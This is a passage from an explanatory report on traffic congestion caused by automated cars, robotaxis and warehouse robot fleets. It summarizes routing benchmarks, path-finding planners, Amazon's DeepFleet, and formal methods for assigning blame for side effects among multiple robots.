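The learning methods themselves have had discouraging results in larger tests. *URB*, a benchmark for routing algorithms (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), switched 40 per cent of drivers to automated cars in three real street networks. The automated cars trained for 6,000 simulated days with one of four algorithms. Two rewarded each car for keeping its own trip short, and two rewarded all automated cars for keeping their average trip short. The human drivers did not adapt. Travel times are in minutes, and each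 algorithm's figure is from the best of three runs.

| Town | Drivers | Before automation | Automated cars, best algorithm | That algorithm's reward | Automated cars, empty-road rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Arnoult, France | 222 | 3.15 | 3.12 | Fleet-wide | 3.01 |
| Provins, France | 523 | 2.80 | 2.92 | Selfish | 2.76 |
| Ingolstadt, Germany | 1,035 | 4.21 | 4.55 | Fleet-wide | 4.37 |

The empty-road rule in the last column sends each car down the route that would be fastest without traffic. It needs no training, and it beat every learning algorithm in all three towns. In St. Arnoult it shortened the automated cars' trips by about eight seconds and lengthened human drivers' trips by about six. The average for everyone stayed at 3.15 minutes, so the time the automated cars gained came entirely from the human drivers. The best learning algorithm also lengthened human drivers' trips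 by about six seconds in St. Arnoult, but hardly changed them in Ingolstadt.

### Why simultaneous learning is unstable

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) shows what goes wrong in a much smaller simulation, where 22 drivers choose between two routes. The shorter route ends at a junction where its traffic must give way to cars from the longer one. The trip takes 53 seconds on average if everybody takes the shorter route, because nobody has to wait at the junction, and 66 seconds if everybody takes the longer one.

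When a single automated car joined 21 human drivers, every algorithm tested quickly found the best route. The human drivers did the same thing every day, so what the car learned one day was still true the next.

This is no longer true with ten learners. Each car must sometimes try the longer route in order to learn. On a day when several do so, the cars on the shorter route have to wait for them, so the shorter route looks bad. More cars then choose the longer route, which makes the shorter one even slower. Each car's experience goes out of date because the other nine change the conditions as they learn.

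Five of the seven algorithms were still choosing almost at random after 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years. With one of them, automated cars averaged 72 seconds and human drivers 71.5. Convergence problems began with as few as three to five learners.

The two algorithms that did settle both led the whole system to the worse arrangement when human drivers could also change routes. With one of them, MAPPO, human drivers' trips ended up taking 78 seconds and automated cars' trips 66. In the URB towns, where human drivers kept to their usual routes, MAPPO did little better than choosing routes at random.

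Psarou and colleagues argue that no simulator reproduces human route choice well enough, so part of the learning would have to happen on real streets. That would slow human drivers. In URB's simulation of Ingolstadt, even the best algorithm added an average of 40 seconds to human drivers' trips during training. But a company could instead use an ordinary route planner, or let only a few cars learn at a time. The instability is therefore a good reason to avoid one method of routing, but weak evidence about what robotaxis will do.

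### Charging each car for the delay it causes

A better reward can make the learning steadier. In the same 22-car network, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, re-ran each simulated day once for every automated car, leaving that car out, to measure how much it had delayed the others. They then deducted that delay from the car's reward. In one sample, a car on the longer route had delayed another car by 21 seconds at the junction.

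With the selfish reward, automated cars averaged 62 to 66 seconds and human drivers 64 to 70. With the deduction, the averages fell to 58 or 59 seconds for automated cars and 51 or 52 for human drivers. But this network suits the method unusually well, because the route that is best for each driver is also best for all. When the researchers tried the same idea in St. Arnoult, with 10 automated cars among 111 vehicles, the deduction cut only five seconds from a combined travel time of more than seven and a half hours.

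The most convincing test is also the newest. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, went back to Ingolstadt and Provins and trained automated cars for 10,000 simulated days. The reward was

*r* = −*t* − *βm*,

where *t* is the car's own travel time, *m* is the total delay it causes to all other vehicles, and *β* sets how much that delay counts. In the river example at equilibrium, *m* is about 23 minutes on the short route and 3 on the long one. With *β* = 0.1, the short route would score −18.7 and the long one −16.7, so a car would have a reason to take the long route.

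In Ingolstadt, with 40 per cent of cars automated and *β* = 0, the automated cars' trips took 3.7 per cent less time and human drivers' trips took 1.7 per cent more. Unlike the algorithms in URB, the learners were now faster than the drivers they had replaced. With *β* = 0.1, the increase for human drivers fell to 1.1 per cent. On a trip of about four minutes, human drivers lost four seconds with *β* = 0, and the new reward reduced that delay by between one and two seconds.

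The social reward also did not appear to hurt the automated cars. The paper reports that it helped them, but their gain rose only from 3.74 to 3.79 per cent, while repeated runs differed by about 0.7 percentage points. Larger values of *β* reduced the automated cars' gain. At 0.2, it fell by 1.3 points, while human drivers gained another 0.1.

Some cars also have to take slower routes. When the researchers applied the social reward only to the tenth of automated cars with the most influence on traffic, those cars' trips became 0.2 per cent longer than before automation, while the other automated cars' trips became 4.2 per cent shorter. A robotaxi company that did this would give some passengers a slower ride to benefit other people, presumably at the same fare.

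These results also depend on human drivers not responding to changes in traffic. In Ingolstadt, they kept choosing routes by their old habits during both training and the final test. Real drivers would notice a road getting emptier. Suppose 200 automated cars in the river example choose routes only to reduce everyone's total travel time, while human drivers always take the faster route. The automated cars would all take the long route. Human drivers would then move to the short one until it again held 755 cars, and nobody would save any time. Average travel time would fall only with more than 245 automated cars.

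Yi and Wei (2026) analyze this problem in general in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*. They derive conditions under which fully altruistic cars shorten total travel time, leave it unchanged or lengthen it, depending on the network. A social reward that works when human drivers' habits are held fixed could therefore fail or do harm once those drivers adjust.

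### Driving slowly to avoid parking fees

A driverless car that has dropped off its owner does not have to park. Millard-Ball (2019) argues in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* that it may be cheaper to keep the car moving than to park it, and cheapest to keep it moving very slowly. The model is a forecast about privately owned cars that can drive empty, and does not describe existing traffic.

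Parking in downtown San Francisco cost an average of $2.94 an hour for trips with paid parking. An electric car circling at 14 kilometres an hour, the average afternoon speed on the main downtown streets, would cost $1.98 an hour in electricity and wear. At 2 kilometres an hour, it would cost $0.48. Because the car is circling only to pass the time, its owner saves money when traffic is slower.

Millard-Ball tested whether such cars could create the jam themselves. The simulation released 7,500 of them into downtown San Francisco, one every two seconds. At each junction, a car turned into the slowest street available, with exceptions to keep it out of dead ends and total gridlock. The cars did not communicate, but a few hundred were enough for them to cluster. When there were 4,000 cars, less than 15 per cent of peak parking demand, their speed had fallen below 2 kilometres an hour. Cars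 that turned at random stayed about 5 kilometres an hour faster, so seeking out congestion caused much of the slowdown.

This effect requires multiple cars, because a single car cannot cause a jam and would pay the full $1.98. The jam was confined to a small part of the street network.

A press release from UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university at the time, gives the number of cars needed as 2,000 and the speed as under 2 miles an hour. Both could be right, since 2 miles an hour is 3.2 kilometres an hour and slowing traffic to that speed would take fewer cars.

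Millard-Ball then assigned each of about 86,000 daily trips its cheapest option. For 39 per cent of trips, parking was already free. For another 13 per cent, the car would go to a free space on a street further out, for 8 per cent it would go home, and for 40 per cent it would circle. Dividing the cost per trip by the cost per hour gives an average of about 80 minutes of circling. If the circling trips are spread over 12 hours of the day, some 3,800 cars would be circling at once. This is almost exactly the number needed to produce the low speed that makes circling cheap, so the forecast is self-consistent.

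It is less clear how the jam would start. At today's speeds, circling would be the cheapest choice for only 6 per cent of trips rather than 40 per cent, and most of the cars that no longer circled would use free street parking. The simulation also leaves out congestion from other traffic, which would help the cars slow down, and the police officers and angry drivers who might stop them.

Millard-Ball's main forecast is that car travel to, from and within downtown would increase by 106 per cent. Circling and detours to free parking account for only 8 percentage points of that. The other 98 come from people making more car trips because parking would be 90 per cent cheaper. The 98-point figure is based on a rule of thumb that a 10 per cent price cut produces about 3 per cent more trips. Applying that rule to a 90 per cent cut is a bold extrapolation, and other plausible values for the effect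 of price on trips give increases from 62 to 152 per cent.

### What robotaxis do between trips

Robotaxi operators have less reason than private owners to let their cars crawl in traffic. A private car may not be needed until its owner returns at five o'clock, but a robotaxi has to reach its next passenger quickly and earns nothing in a jam. A jam also delays the operator's other cars, as on the short route across the river. Millard-Ball expects shared fleets to ease the problem but not remove it, because an operator with idle cars at midday would still look for free parking or let them circle.

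Waymo says it would rather park its cars than drive them empty, because every unnecessary mile costs it money for energy, wear and risk (Streetsblog USA, 2026). It cites a model that researchers at two Californian universities built at its request, in which waiting at the kerb cut empty miles by more than 60 per cent. A spokesman also told Streetsblog San Francisco (2026) that kerb parking is important for reducing empty driving. Waymo has an obvious interest in free kerb space, but its argument about costs is sound because it pays for the electricity and tyres itself.

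An article in Streetsblog San Francisco (2026) suggested the opposite, that empty robotaxis are "more or less, driving around aimlessly", but acknowledged that it is unclear exactly what they do.

Waymo reports that its cars drove 11.6 million miles without a passenger in California from April to June 2026, which fits neither parking everywhere nor crawling. Covering that distance at 2 kilometres an hour would have taken about 4,300 cars driving day and night, roughly twice as many as Waymo had in the San Francisco area and Los Angeles together. Most of the empty driving must therefore have been at ordinary speeds, on the way to passengers or to places where demand was likely.

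A little crawling could easily go unnoticed in the same figures, because a car that crawls for an hour adds only just over a mile. Regulators would need the speeds of empty cars to detect it. There appear to be no reports so far of robotaxis seeking out congestion to save money. The cars that lined up on a Miami street in December 2026 caused something closer to the opposite problem, because they blocked a resident by standing still.

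No one seems to have measured the routing effects on a real street either. Robotaxis still make up far too little of the traffic for a loss of 1 or 2 per cent to stand out from ordinary day-to-day variation. The nearest observed case is the dead-end block of 15th Avenue in San Francisco, where Waymo cars with the same map kept choosing the same street, but those cars were obeying road signs, not competing for a faster route.

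The basic prediction about routes is hard to doubt, because it assumes only that roads slow down as they fill up. The effect on human drivers is much less certain. They gained in the river simulation once the fleet's share passed about a quarter, but lost in the Csömör and Ingolstadt simulations at shares of 31 and 40 per cent. One likely reason is that a single operator directed the whole fleet in the river simulation, whereas each car in the two towns learned for itself. A robotaxi company could use either method. All of these experiments come from the same research group in Kraków, and another group's assumptions about human drivers might change the size of the losses or turn them into gains.

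## Simulations and operating data: congestion among warehouse robots

Much of the uncertainty in the town simulations came from guesses about how human drivers would react. Warehouse robot floors have no human drivers, and central software plans every robot's route, so simulations of robot traffic should be more reliable. In these simulations, robots still crowd each other, and beyond a certain number, each extra robot reduces the team's total output.

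### Many robots on one grid

Researchers call the routing problem multi-agent path finding. They model the floor as a grid of cells and time as a series of steps. At each step, a robot either stays in its cell or moves to a neighbouring one. No two robots may be in the same cell at once, and no two may swap cells, because they would collide on the way. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) defines the continuous version as one in which robots keep receiving new goals and the planner tries to maximize throughput, the number of goals the robots reach per step.

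In the earlier example of a deadlock, four robots stand in a ring and each waits for the next one's cell. Robot 1 has to move from A to B, robot 2 from B to C, robot 3 from C to D and robot 4 from D to A. All four could move at the same time without breaking either rule. The deadlock arises because the software determines each robot's move separately.

A fast planner called PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking) finds the joint move. At each step it works as follows:

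1. It ranks the robots, usually putting those that have gone longest without reaching a goal first.
2. The top robot claims the neighbouring cell closest to its goal.
3. If another robot is in that cell, it inherits the top rank and must choose next. It may not pick a claimed cell or swap places with the robot pushing it.
4. That robot may push a third one in the same way, and so on.
5. If a robot in this chain has nowhere to go, it stays put, and the robot behind it tries its next-best cell.
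6. The planner then turns to the highest-ranked robot that still has no move.

In the ring, robot 1 claims B, which pushes robot 2 to C, robot 3 to D and robot 4 to A, the cell robot 1 is leaving. PIBT works less well in dead ends, where a robot's only way out is through the robot pushing it.

PIBT chooses one step at a time, so its routes are often longer than necessary. Finding the best routes for all the robots is far harder. Each robot has up to five options per step, so ten robots have up to 5^10, or about 9.8 million, joint actions, and 100 robots have up to about 8 × 10^69. Good planners rule out most of these without checking them, but optimal planners' computing time still grows exponentially with the number of robots.

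*Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach that won the overall prize in the 2023 League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics that allowed one second of planning per step. More careful planners could handle at most hundreds of robots in that time. The PIBT algorithm needed a quarter of a second for 10,000 robots, so the winning team used it for a first plan and spent the remaining time improving the routes of small groups.

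Planners have improved since then. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (2026) presents one that also plans each step for 10,000 robots within a second, and achieves about 30 per cent more throughput than PIBT. Khan's *Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots* (2026), from Amazon, reports near-optimal routing at the scale of a whole warehouse. The method treats the robots like material to be moved from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. *Optimal and Scalable MAPF via Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport and Schrödinger Bridges* (2026) uses the same approach to estimate which moves are likely to be useful, then searches only those. In one example with 80 robots, about a third of the possible moves were enough to find the best plan.

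### When more robots do less work

Even a good planner cannot create more space when robots fill the floor. Jiang and colleagues tested 100 to 800 robots on a small map with 819 free cells and randomly placed obstacles. The table shows the best throughput among the methods they compared at each fleet size. The last column is the number of robots divided by the throughput.

| Robots | Cells occupied | Goals reached per step | Steps each robot needs per goal |
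|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 3.20 | 31 |
| 200 | 24% | 5.72 | 35 |
| 400 | 49% | 7.04 | 57 |
| 600 | 73% | 5.26 | 114 |
| 800 | 98% | 1.72 | 465 |

Doubling the team from 200 to 400 robots raised throughput by only 23 per cent, and adding another 200 lowered it by 25 per cent. The extra robots reached goals themselves, but they reduced the number the others reached by more than that. A team of 800 robots had little more than half the throughput of a team of 100.

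Most warehouses leave far more of the floor empty than this, but the number of robots at which throughput starts to fall depends heavily on the layout. On another competition map, with 43,151 cells, Jiang and colleagues had 4,000 robots and achieved the highest throughput with only 2,500 of them active, occupying about 6 per cent of the cells. The other 1,500 had no errands and moved aside when another robot needed to pass. Without this measure, throughput was 47 per cent lower.

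Traffic rules can help even more than removing robots. On a warehouse map with 8,000 robots, the team gave some directions of travel a lower penalty in route planning, so that robots tended to form streams instead of meeting head-on. Throughput rose from 10.4 to 30.1 goals per step with PIBT and from 5.9 to 31.3 with the team's own planner.

Surprisingly, the more careful planner did worse than PIBT when there were no traffic rules. It improved the robots' routes over the next ten steps or so but didn't account for the congestion they would cause later. Jiang and colleagues think shortsighted planning and congestion make each other worse, because the planner's estimate of the remaining travel time becomes less accurate as the floor gets more crowded.

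Assigning tasks without regard to traffic also reduces throughput. *Robotic warehousing operations* (2024) compares a schedule that limits the traffic at each intersection with one that ignores congestion. Once the researchers took congestion into account, the second schedule had 17 to 28 per cent less throughput. *GRAND* (2025) reports that a learned method of assigning tasks beat a winning League entry by 4 to 10 per cent. In one test with 200 robots, it also cut by a fifth the number of times a robot could not make its preferred move. The nearest free robot is therefore not always the best one to send, because its trip can slow other robots, much as one driver's fastest route can slow other drivers.

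Congestion can also take a long time to appear. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) ran a learned policy with 10,000 robots for 10,000 steps. The researchers trained the policy three times, changing only the random numbers used. On street maps of Berlin and Paris, throughput held up in some cases, but in others jams built up and never cleared. These jams apparently formed in large areas where traffic had to leave the way it came in. An operator who tested one trained copy could not assume that a retrained copy would behave the same.

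### Turning, acceleration and delay

The robots in most of these simulations move one cell per step and never run late, but real robots have to slow down, stop and turn. In *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran plans in a physics simulator whose robots had a top speed of 0.5 metres per second, accelerated at 0.4 metres per second squared and took three seconds to turn 90 degrees. At those settings, a straight 10-metre trip takes about 21 seconds and a 10-metre trip with four turns takes about 38, though a simple planner treats them as taking the same time.

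When the planner took turning into account, the robots' average travel time in the simulator fell by 27 to 33 per cent. It fell by a further 17 to 20 per cent when the planner also accounted for speed and acceleration. The simulated robots turn slowly, so the gain would probably be smaller for more agile ones. More realistic planning also takes more computing time, and including turns reduced the number of robots the planner could handle by up to 40 per cent.

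*Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) presents a version of the path-planning algorithm PIBT that accounts for turns. In ten simulated factory cases, its plans looked longer than those of ordinary PIBT, but the robots finished sooner in all ten.

Turning also makes congestion worse, because a robot needs more steps to get out of another's way. The League's rules included turns. On the warehouse map, without any traffic rules, Jiang and colleagues' planner achieved little more than half of PIBT's throughput with turns, but nearly three times PIBT's throughput when they removed turns. Researchers who tested only the model without turns would have picked the wrong planner.

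Delays need a different remedy because events such as a wheel slipping can't be predicted when the routes are planned. Yan and colleagues' physics simulator uses a common one: it keeps the planned order in which robots pass through each cell but drops the planned times. Suppose robot 1 should cross a junction before robot 2 but gets stuck for 30 seconds on the way. Robot 2 then waits at the empty junction, as does every robot queuing behind it. Keeping the order fixed prevents collisions but spreads one robot's delay to others. Newer methods can change the order while the robots are moving.

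Replanning routes more often does not always relieve congestion. Computing a plan takes time, so the planner has to predict where each robot will be when the new plan is ready. In simulations with up to 2,000 robots, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices*, found that these predictions never exactly matched the robots' actual progress. Frequent replanning helped on some crowded maps, but it could also let timing errors accumulate.

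Planners that account for acceleration are catching up in the number of robots they can handle. *Real-Time Kinodynamic Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (2026) tested its methods with about a thousand robots, while the older methods in its comparison solved cases with at most 100. A large Amazon floor has a couple of thousand robots.

### DeepFleet

Amazon can avoid some of these modelling problems by learning from what its robots have done. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes four AI models trained on the movements of robots in Amazon warehouses around the world. On some floors the robots carry shelves, and on others they carry parcels to chutes.

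Each model uses the recent past to predict what every robot on the floor will do next. The researchers fed each model's predictions back into it to forecast a full minute, then compared the forecasts with what happened on seven floors over seven days that they had kept out of the training data. The main measure of congestion is the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way.

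| Design | Main input | Average error in robots' positions | Error in congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of connected cells | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot together with the whole floor | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The floor as a picture with one pixel per cell | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

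The congestion errors are relative, so if robots actually lost 20 per cent of their time to congestion, an error of 3.4 per cent would mean a forecast of about 19.3 or 20.7 per cent. The robot-centric model is good at forecasting the amount of congestion, although it often places individual robots several metres from their actual positions. The comparison between designs is less certain, because the models differed greatly in size and amount of training data. The graph-floor model was by far the smallest, with 13 million parameters against 97 million for the robot-centric model.

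Amazon knows exactly which programs its robots run, so it could in principle simulate their traffic. But Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, and that the fleet already uses all the available time to improve its plans.

The best-known figure about DeepFleet is a 10 per cent gain, but little evidence supports it. In its 2025 announcement, Amazon wrote that the model "will improve" the fleet's travel efficiency by 10 per cent, and also described this as 10 per cent less travel time. Amazon Science later wrote that DeepFleet was already increasing the efficiency of robot deployments by that amount. Neither source gives a baseline or a method of measurement. The research paper evaluates only the model's predictions and describes its use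 in warehouses as work in progress.

A 10 per cent cut in total travel time would be impressive. If robots lose 20 per cent of their travel time to congestion, achieving that cut through less congestion alone would require removing half of the loss. Better task assignment could contribute by shortening the trips themselves. Improving traffic is also harder than predicting it, because the models were trained on data from robots that followed the existing planner. Once Amazon changes routes in response to a forecast, the traffic will differ from the training data.

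DeepFleet's outputs are the robots' next moves and states, and none concerns people. Its inputs are each robot's position, heading, goal and load, along with the layout and use of the floor. According to the paper, the robot-floor design could accept no-go zones as an additional input, so engineers could mark where people are working. But it would still predict only how the robots respond, not whether a worker is waiting or has a clear way out. Amazon does not appear to have published a successor that predicts these things.

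### Delays for robots and delays for people

Operators have a reason to stop robots from delaying each other because those delays reduce throughput, but robots that delay people may not affect throughput at all. For example, if three robots block the way to the first-aid room during a quiet hour, all orders still leave on time.

The omission is explicit in some research. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) had an AI coding agent write and improve routing programs for the League's 2024 maps. The agent's goal was to maximize throughput within limits on collisions, task assignment, computing time and memory. This goal gives the agent no reason to keep an aisle clear unless a jam there would slow the robots. To account for other effects of a jam, the goal would need to include a penalty for blocked corridors, as some formal models do.

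Even a model that includes people may measure only the effects on robots. In *CARVS*, Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026) simulate warehouses where people load goods onto robots in the aisles. Each robot must stand still until a worker arrives and finishes loading it, and in a narrow aisle it blocks other robots. Standard planners performed badly, in some scenarios completing less than a tenth of the tasks they completed at their best.

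Li and colleagues designed their planner to avoid such jams, which should help workers too. But it maximizes the number of completed tasks, and the model includes only collisions between robots. The simulated workers do not block robots, so there is no penalty when a worker has to squeeze past a row of waiting robots. The planner also has no information about where people are, because most warehouses do not track them. If it fails to find a plan in time, every robot stops for that step while people carry on working, which can delay robots that workers at the packing stations are waiting for.

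### People on the robot floor

In Amazon warehouses where robots carry the shelves, people normally stay outside the robot area, but they sometimes have to enter it to repair a machine or pick up fallen items. An Amazon manager told TechCrunch that workers used to mark out the cells where they would be so that the traffic planner could send robots around them.

Amazon later introduced a vest, in fact a belt with braces, that signals the wearer's presence to the robots. Engadget's *Amazon made a vest to keep robots from pummeling humans* (2019) reports that the robots slow down and steer away, so Amazon does not have to shut down the whole operation for a quick fix. At one site, 25 to 30 people on a shift wear the vest. A worker there told Amazon that he switches on an access path before walking out to fetch an item. Robots stop if they come too close to him.

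The protected area around a worker moves the delay elsewhere on the floor. Suppose a floor has eight parallel lanes, each carrying 10 robots a minute and able to carry 12. If a worker's path closes one lane, the other seven can carry all 80 robots. If it closes two, the remaining six can carry only 72, and a queue grows by eight robots a minute. After five minutes, 40 robots are waiting, perhaps far from the worker, and so are the pickers who need their shelves. With half as many robots, closing two lanes would cause no queue.

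Dropped goods cause more delay as the fleet grows. If each robot drops something once in 1,000 hours, a team of 1,000 needs someone to go in and pick up an item about once an hour, and a team of 2,000 needs it twice as often. Each visit to the larger team also interrupts about twice as many robots. Doubling the fleet could therefore quadruple the total delay, even if each robot dropped things no more often.

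The vest protects only people who wear it, and a firefighter arriving in smoke would not have one. Robots also have their own obstacle detection, and Amazon uses barriers and training, but the dispute over moving robots at Andover suggests that firefighters would still need their own stop command. However, stopping every robot for each dropped parcel would be expensive.

Safety standards deal mostly with single machines. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers matters such as braking and detecting a person in the vehicle's path. The American standard R15.08 goes further in its second part, published in 2023, which requires companies that install one robot or a whole fleet at a site to assess the risks of the installation. A careful assessor could therefore ask whether a queue of robots might block an escape route. But both standards are meant to prevent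 injuries, and neither appears to limit how long robots may keep a worker waiting or how many may stand in one aisle.

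## Formal models of harm caused by robots acting together

Planning software can keep an aisle clear for workers only if someone has described a blocked aisle in terms the software can use. Researchers first studied the simpler problem of damage by a single robot, and the methods for groups build on that work.

### Side effects of one robot

Most of this research uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent (any machine or program that acts) making a series of choices. It specifies the possible states, such as the robot's position and load, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Solving the process means finding the policy, or rule for choosing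 actions, with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Suppose a robot has to push a box across a room, each step subtracts 1 point from its reward, and the discount factor is 0.95. A ten-step route loses 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹, or about 8.0 points, and a twelve-step route loses about 9.2. If the shorter route crosses a rug and the reward includes no penalty for dirtying it, the best policy is to push the box over the rug.

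Saisubramanian and colleagues reviewed the remedies for side effects available in 2020. Some methods add a penalty learned from people's feedback. Others forbid the robot to alter anything it is unsure about without a person's permission. A third group penalizes the robot for how much it changes its surroundings from a baseline, such as their state before it started, but this can also penalize changes nobody minds. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that penalties on a robot's impact looked promising for some side effects but left important problems unsolved. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) warns developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

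Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, prioritized the task over avoiding side effects. The robot first works out the best possible result for its task. It then looks for the least harmful policy that falls short of that result by no more than a set allowance, called slack. In principle, a slack of 1.2 points would be enough for the robot to take the box round the rug.

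None of these methods, applied to each robot separately, would prevent three robots from blocking a corridor together. Each robot alone leaves room to pass, so each gets a penalty of zero. In their review, Saisubramanian and colleagues listed side effects among several agents as an open question. They thought a remedy would have to identify precisely which agent's actions had produced the effect. That is possible if one robot in a team scratches a wall, but not if three robots block a corridor, because no single robot's actions produced the blockage.

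### Considerate agents and coordinated groups

One approach is to make an agent's reward depend partly on how others fare. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, trained an agent with the reward

*α*₁ × (its own reward) + *α*₂ × (the rewards others can expect after it finishes).

The weights *α*₁ and *α*₂, called caring coefficients, set how selfish the agent is. The test environment was a small grid world inspired by Minecraft, where agents share tools and a single factory key. Suppose leaving an axe out saves an agent 5 points but makes the next agent lose 20. With *α*₁ = 1 and *α*₂ = 0, the agent leaves the axe out. If *α*₁ stays at 1 and *α*₂ exceeds 0.25, the agent scores higher by returning it.

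This reward penalizes the agent for other agents' losses only when it finishes, so the agent might avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues proved that the best policy does finish if every step has a negative reward, rewards are not discounted and some policy can always finish. They also gave a version for agents that act at the same time.

In both versions, only one agent learns, while the others keep fixed policies. Suppose four robots fill an aisle and a worker can get past only if two of them leave. A considerate robot gains nothing by leaving, because the other three would still block the way. The same is true of the other three, so all four stay.

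*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for robots to adapt together. It links the robots that can jointly cause harm. At each step, every robot lists the actions that keep its own task within the allowed slack, and the linked robots choose the combination with the lowest expected penalty. Two of the four robots in the aisle could then leave at the same time.

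The tests used four to seven simulated robots. In one, robots in neighbouring rooms made a loud noise if they pushed boxes at the same time on certain floors. With six robots, coordination removed about 60 per cent of the side effects, while robots that learned separately and split each penalty equally removed about 50 per cent. The largest reduction was 90 per cent, with seven robots, but those robots used 36 per cent of their slack on average, compared with less than 3 per cent for six robots in a comparable test.

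Slack is also hard to set. In one test, painting robots gave up less than 5 per cent of their task value even when the slack allowed a loss of over 40 per cent. This is partly because the method turns the total slack into a limit on each decision by multiplying it by one minus the discount factor. In the rug example, choosing the longer route loses about 1.17 points in a single decision. With a multiplier of 0.05, the total slack would have to be about 23 points (1.17 ÷ 0.05) to permit that choice, which is nearly three times the points lost over the whole trip.

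### RECON: separate tasks and a shared penalty

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method for larger teams. In the model, each robot has its own task, and its movements and task reward depend only on its own state and actions. If only the tasks mattered, a team of 100 robots could be modeled as 100 separate Markov decision processes.

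The robots also share one penalty for side effects, which depends on features of the joint state that they can change, such as how many of them are carrying big shelves through a corridor. The robots are otherwise independent of one another, and their tasks take priority over reducing the penalty. The penalty is available to a central program but not to the robots.

Their algorithm is called RECON, short for Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors. It has four steps:

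1. Each robot computes the best policy for its own task.
2. A monitor calculates the joint penalty that these policies produce together.
3. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, a second component divides it among the robots according to blame.
4. The robots recompute their policies. The task still comes first, but each robot now also tries to minimize its own share of the penalty.

To calculate blame, RECON imagines changing only the features that matter for the harm and that one robot controls. In the corridor, it changes the size of the robot's shelf but leaves its position alone. Each robot gets a score

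*b* = ½ × (*M* + *ε* + *P* − *L*),

where *P* is the current penalty, *L* is the lowest penalty possible if only this robot's features changed, *M* is the highest penalty possible at all and *ε* is a small constant. The robot's blame is then

*P* × *b* ÷ (the sum of all robots' scores).

The blame therefore always adds up to the full penalty.

### Dividing the blame in a corridor

Suppose two robots with big shelves and one with a small shelf are in the same corridor. Rustagi and Saisubramanian use a logarithmic penalty, and with invented weights of 10 and 2 it could be

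*P* = 10 ln(*N*big + 1) + 2 ln(*N*small + 1),

where *N*big and *N*small are the numbers of big and small shelves. Here *P* = 10 ln 3 + 2 ln 2 = 12.37. The worst case for three robots is three big shelves, so *M* = 10 ln 4 = 13.86.

If "no shelf" is an allowed alternative, removing one big shelf would lower the penalty by 4.05, and removing the small one would lower it by 1.39. If we ignore the tiny *ε*, the scores are ½ × (13.86 + 4.05) = 8.96 for each robot with a big shelf and ½ × (13.86 + 1.39) = 7.62 for the robot with the small shelf. The scores add up to 25.54, so each robot with a big shelf gets a blame of 12.37 × 8.96 ÷ 25.54 = 4.34, and the robot with the small shelf gets 3.69.

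Although a big shelf contributes about three times as much as the small one, these shares are nearly equal because the rescaling term *M* adds the same large amount to every score. The table compares RECON with two other ways of dividing the penalty.

| Method | Each big-shelf robot | Small-shelf robot |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the reduction from removing the shelf | 5.28 | 1.81 |
| Shapley value | 5.49 | 1.39 |
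| RECON | 4.34 | 3.69 |

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, assigns each robot the average amount it adds to the penalty across all the orders in which the robots could arrive. A big shelf adds 6.93 if it is the first big one and 4.05 if it is the second, for an average of 5.49. This seems fairer than RECON's division, but 100 robots could arrive in about 10^158 orders, so an exact calculation is impossible unless the penalty has a simple form.

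RECON's rescaling can assign blame to a robot that contributes nothing. If a fourth robot drove through the corridor without a shelf, the same formula would give it a blame of more than 2.5.

But rescaling is useful when more robots are present than the harm requires. Suppose any two big shelves block the corridor completely, and three robots with big shelves are in it. Removing any one robot would not clear the way, so *P* − *L* is zero for all three. A method based only on this difference would assign no blame, while RECON would give each robot a third of the penalty.

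Rescaling also preserves the order of blame, so if RECON changed only some policies, it would still pick the robots with big shelves first. The near-equal shares matter more when the robots recompute their routes, because the robot with the small shelf then has almost as much reason to avoid the corridor as the others.

### Simulations and two real robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings. In one, underwater robots collected chemical samples and could damage coral if several passed close to it. In another, based on the cooking game Overcooked, robots made soup and had to keep ingredients away from smelly bins. In the third, warehouse robots carried big and small shelves through narrow corridors. Each setting had five maps.

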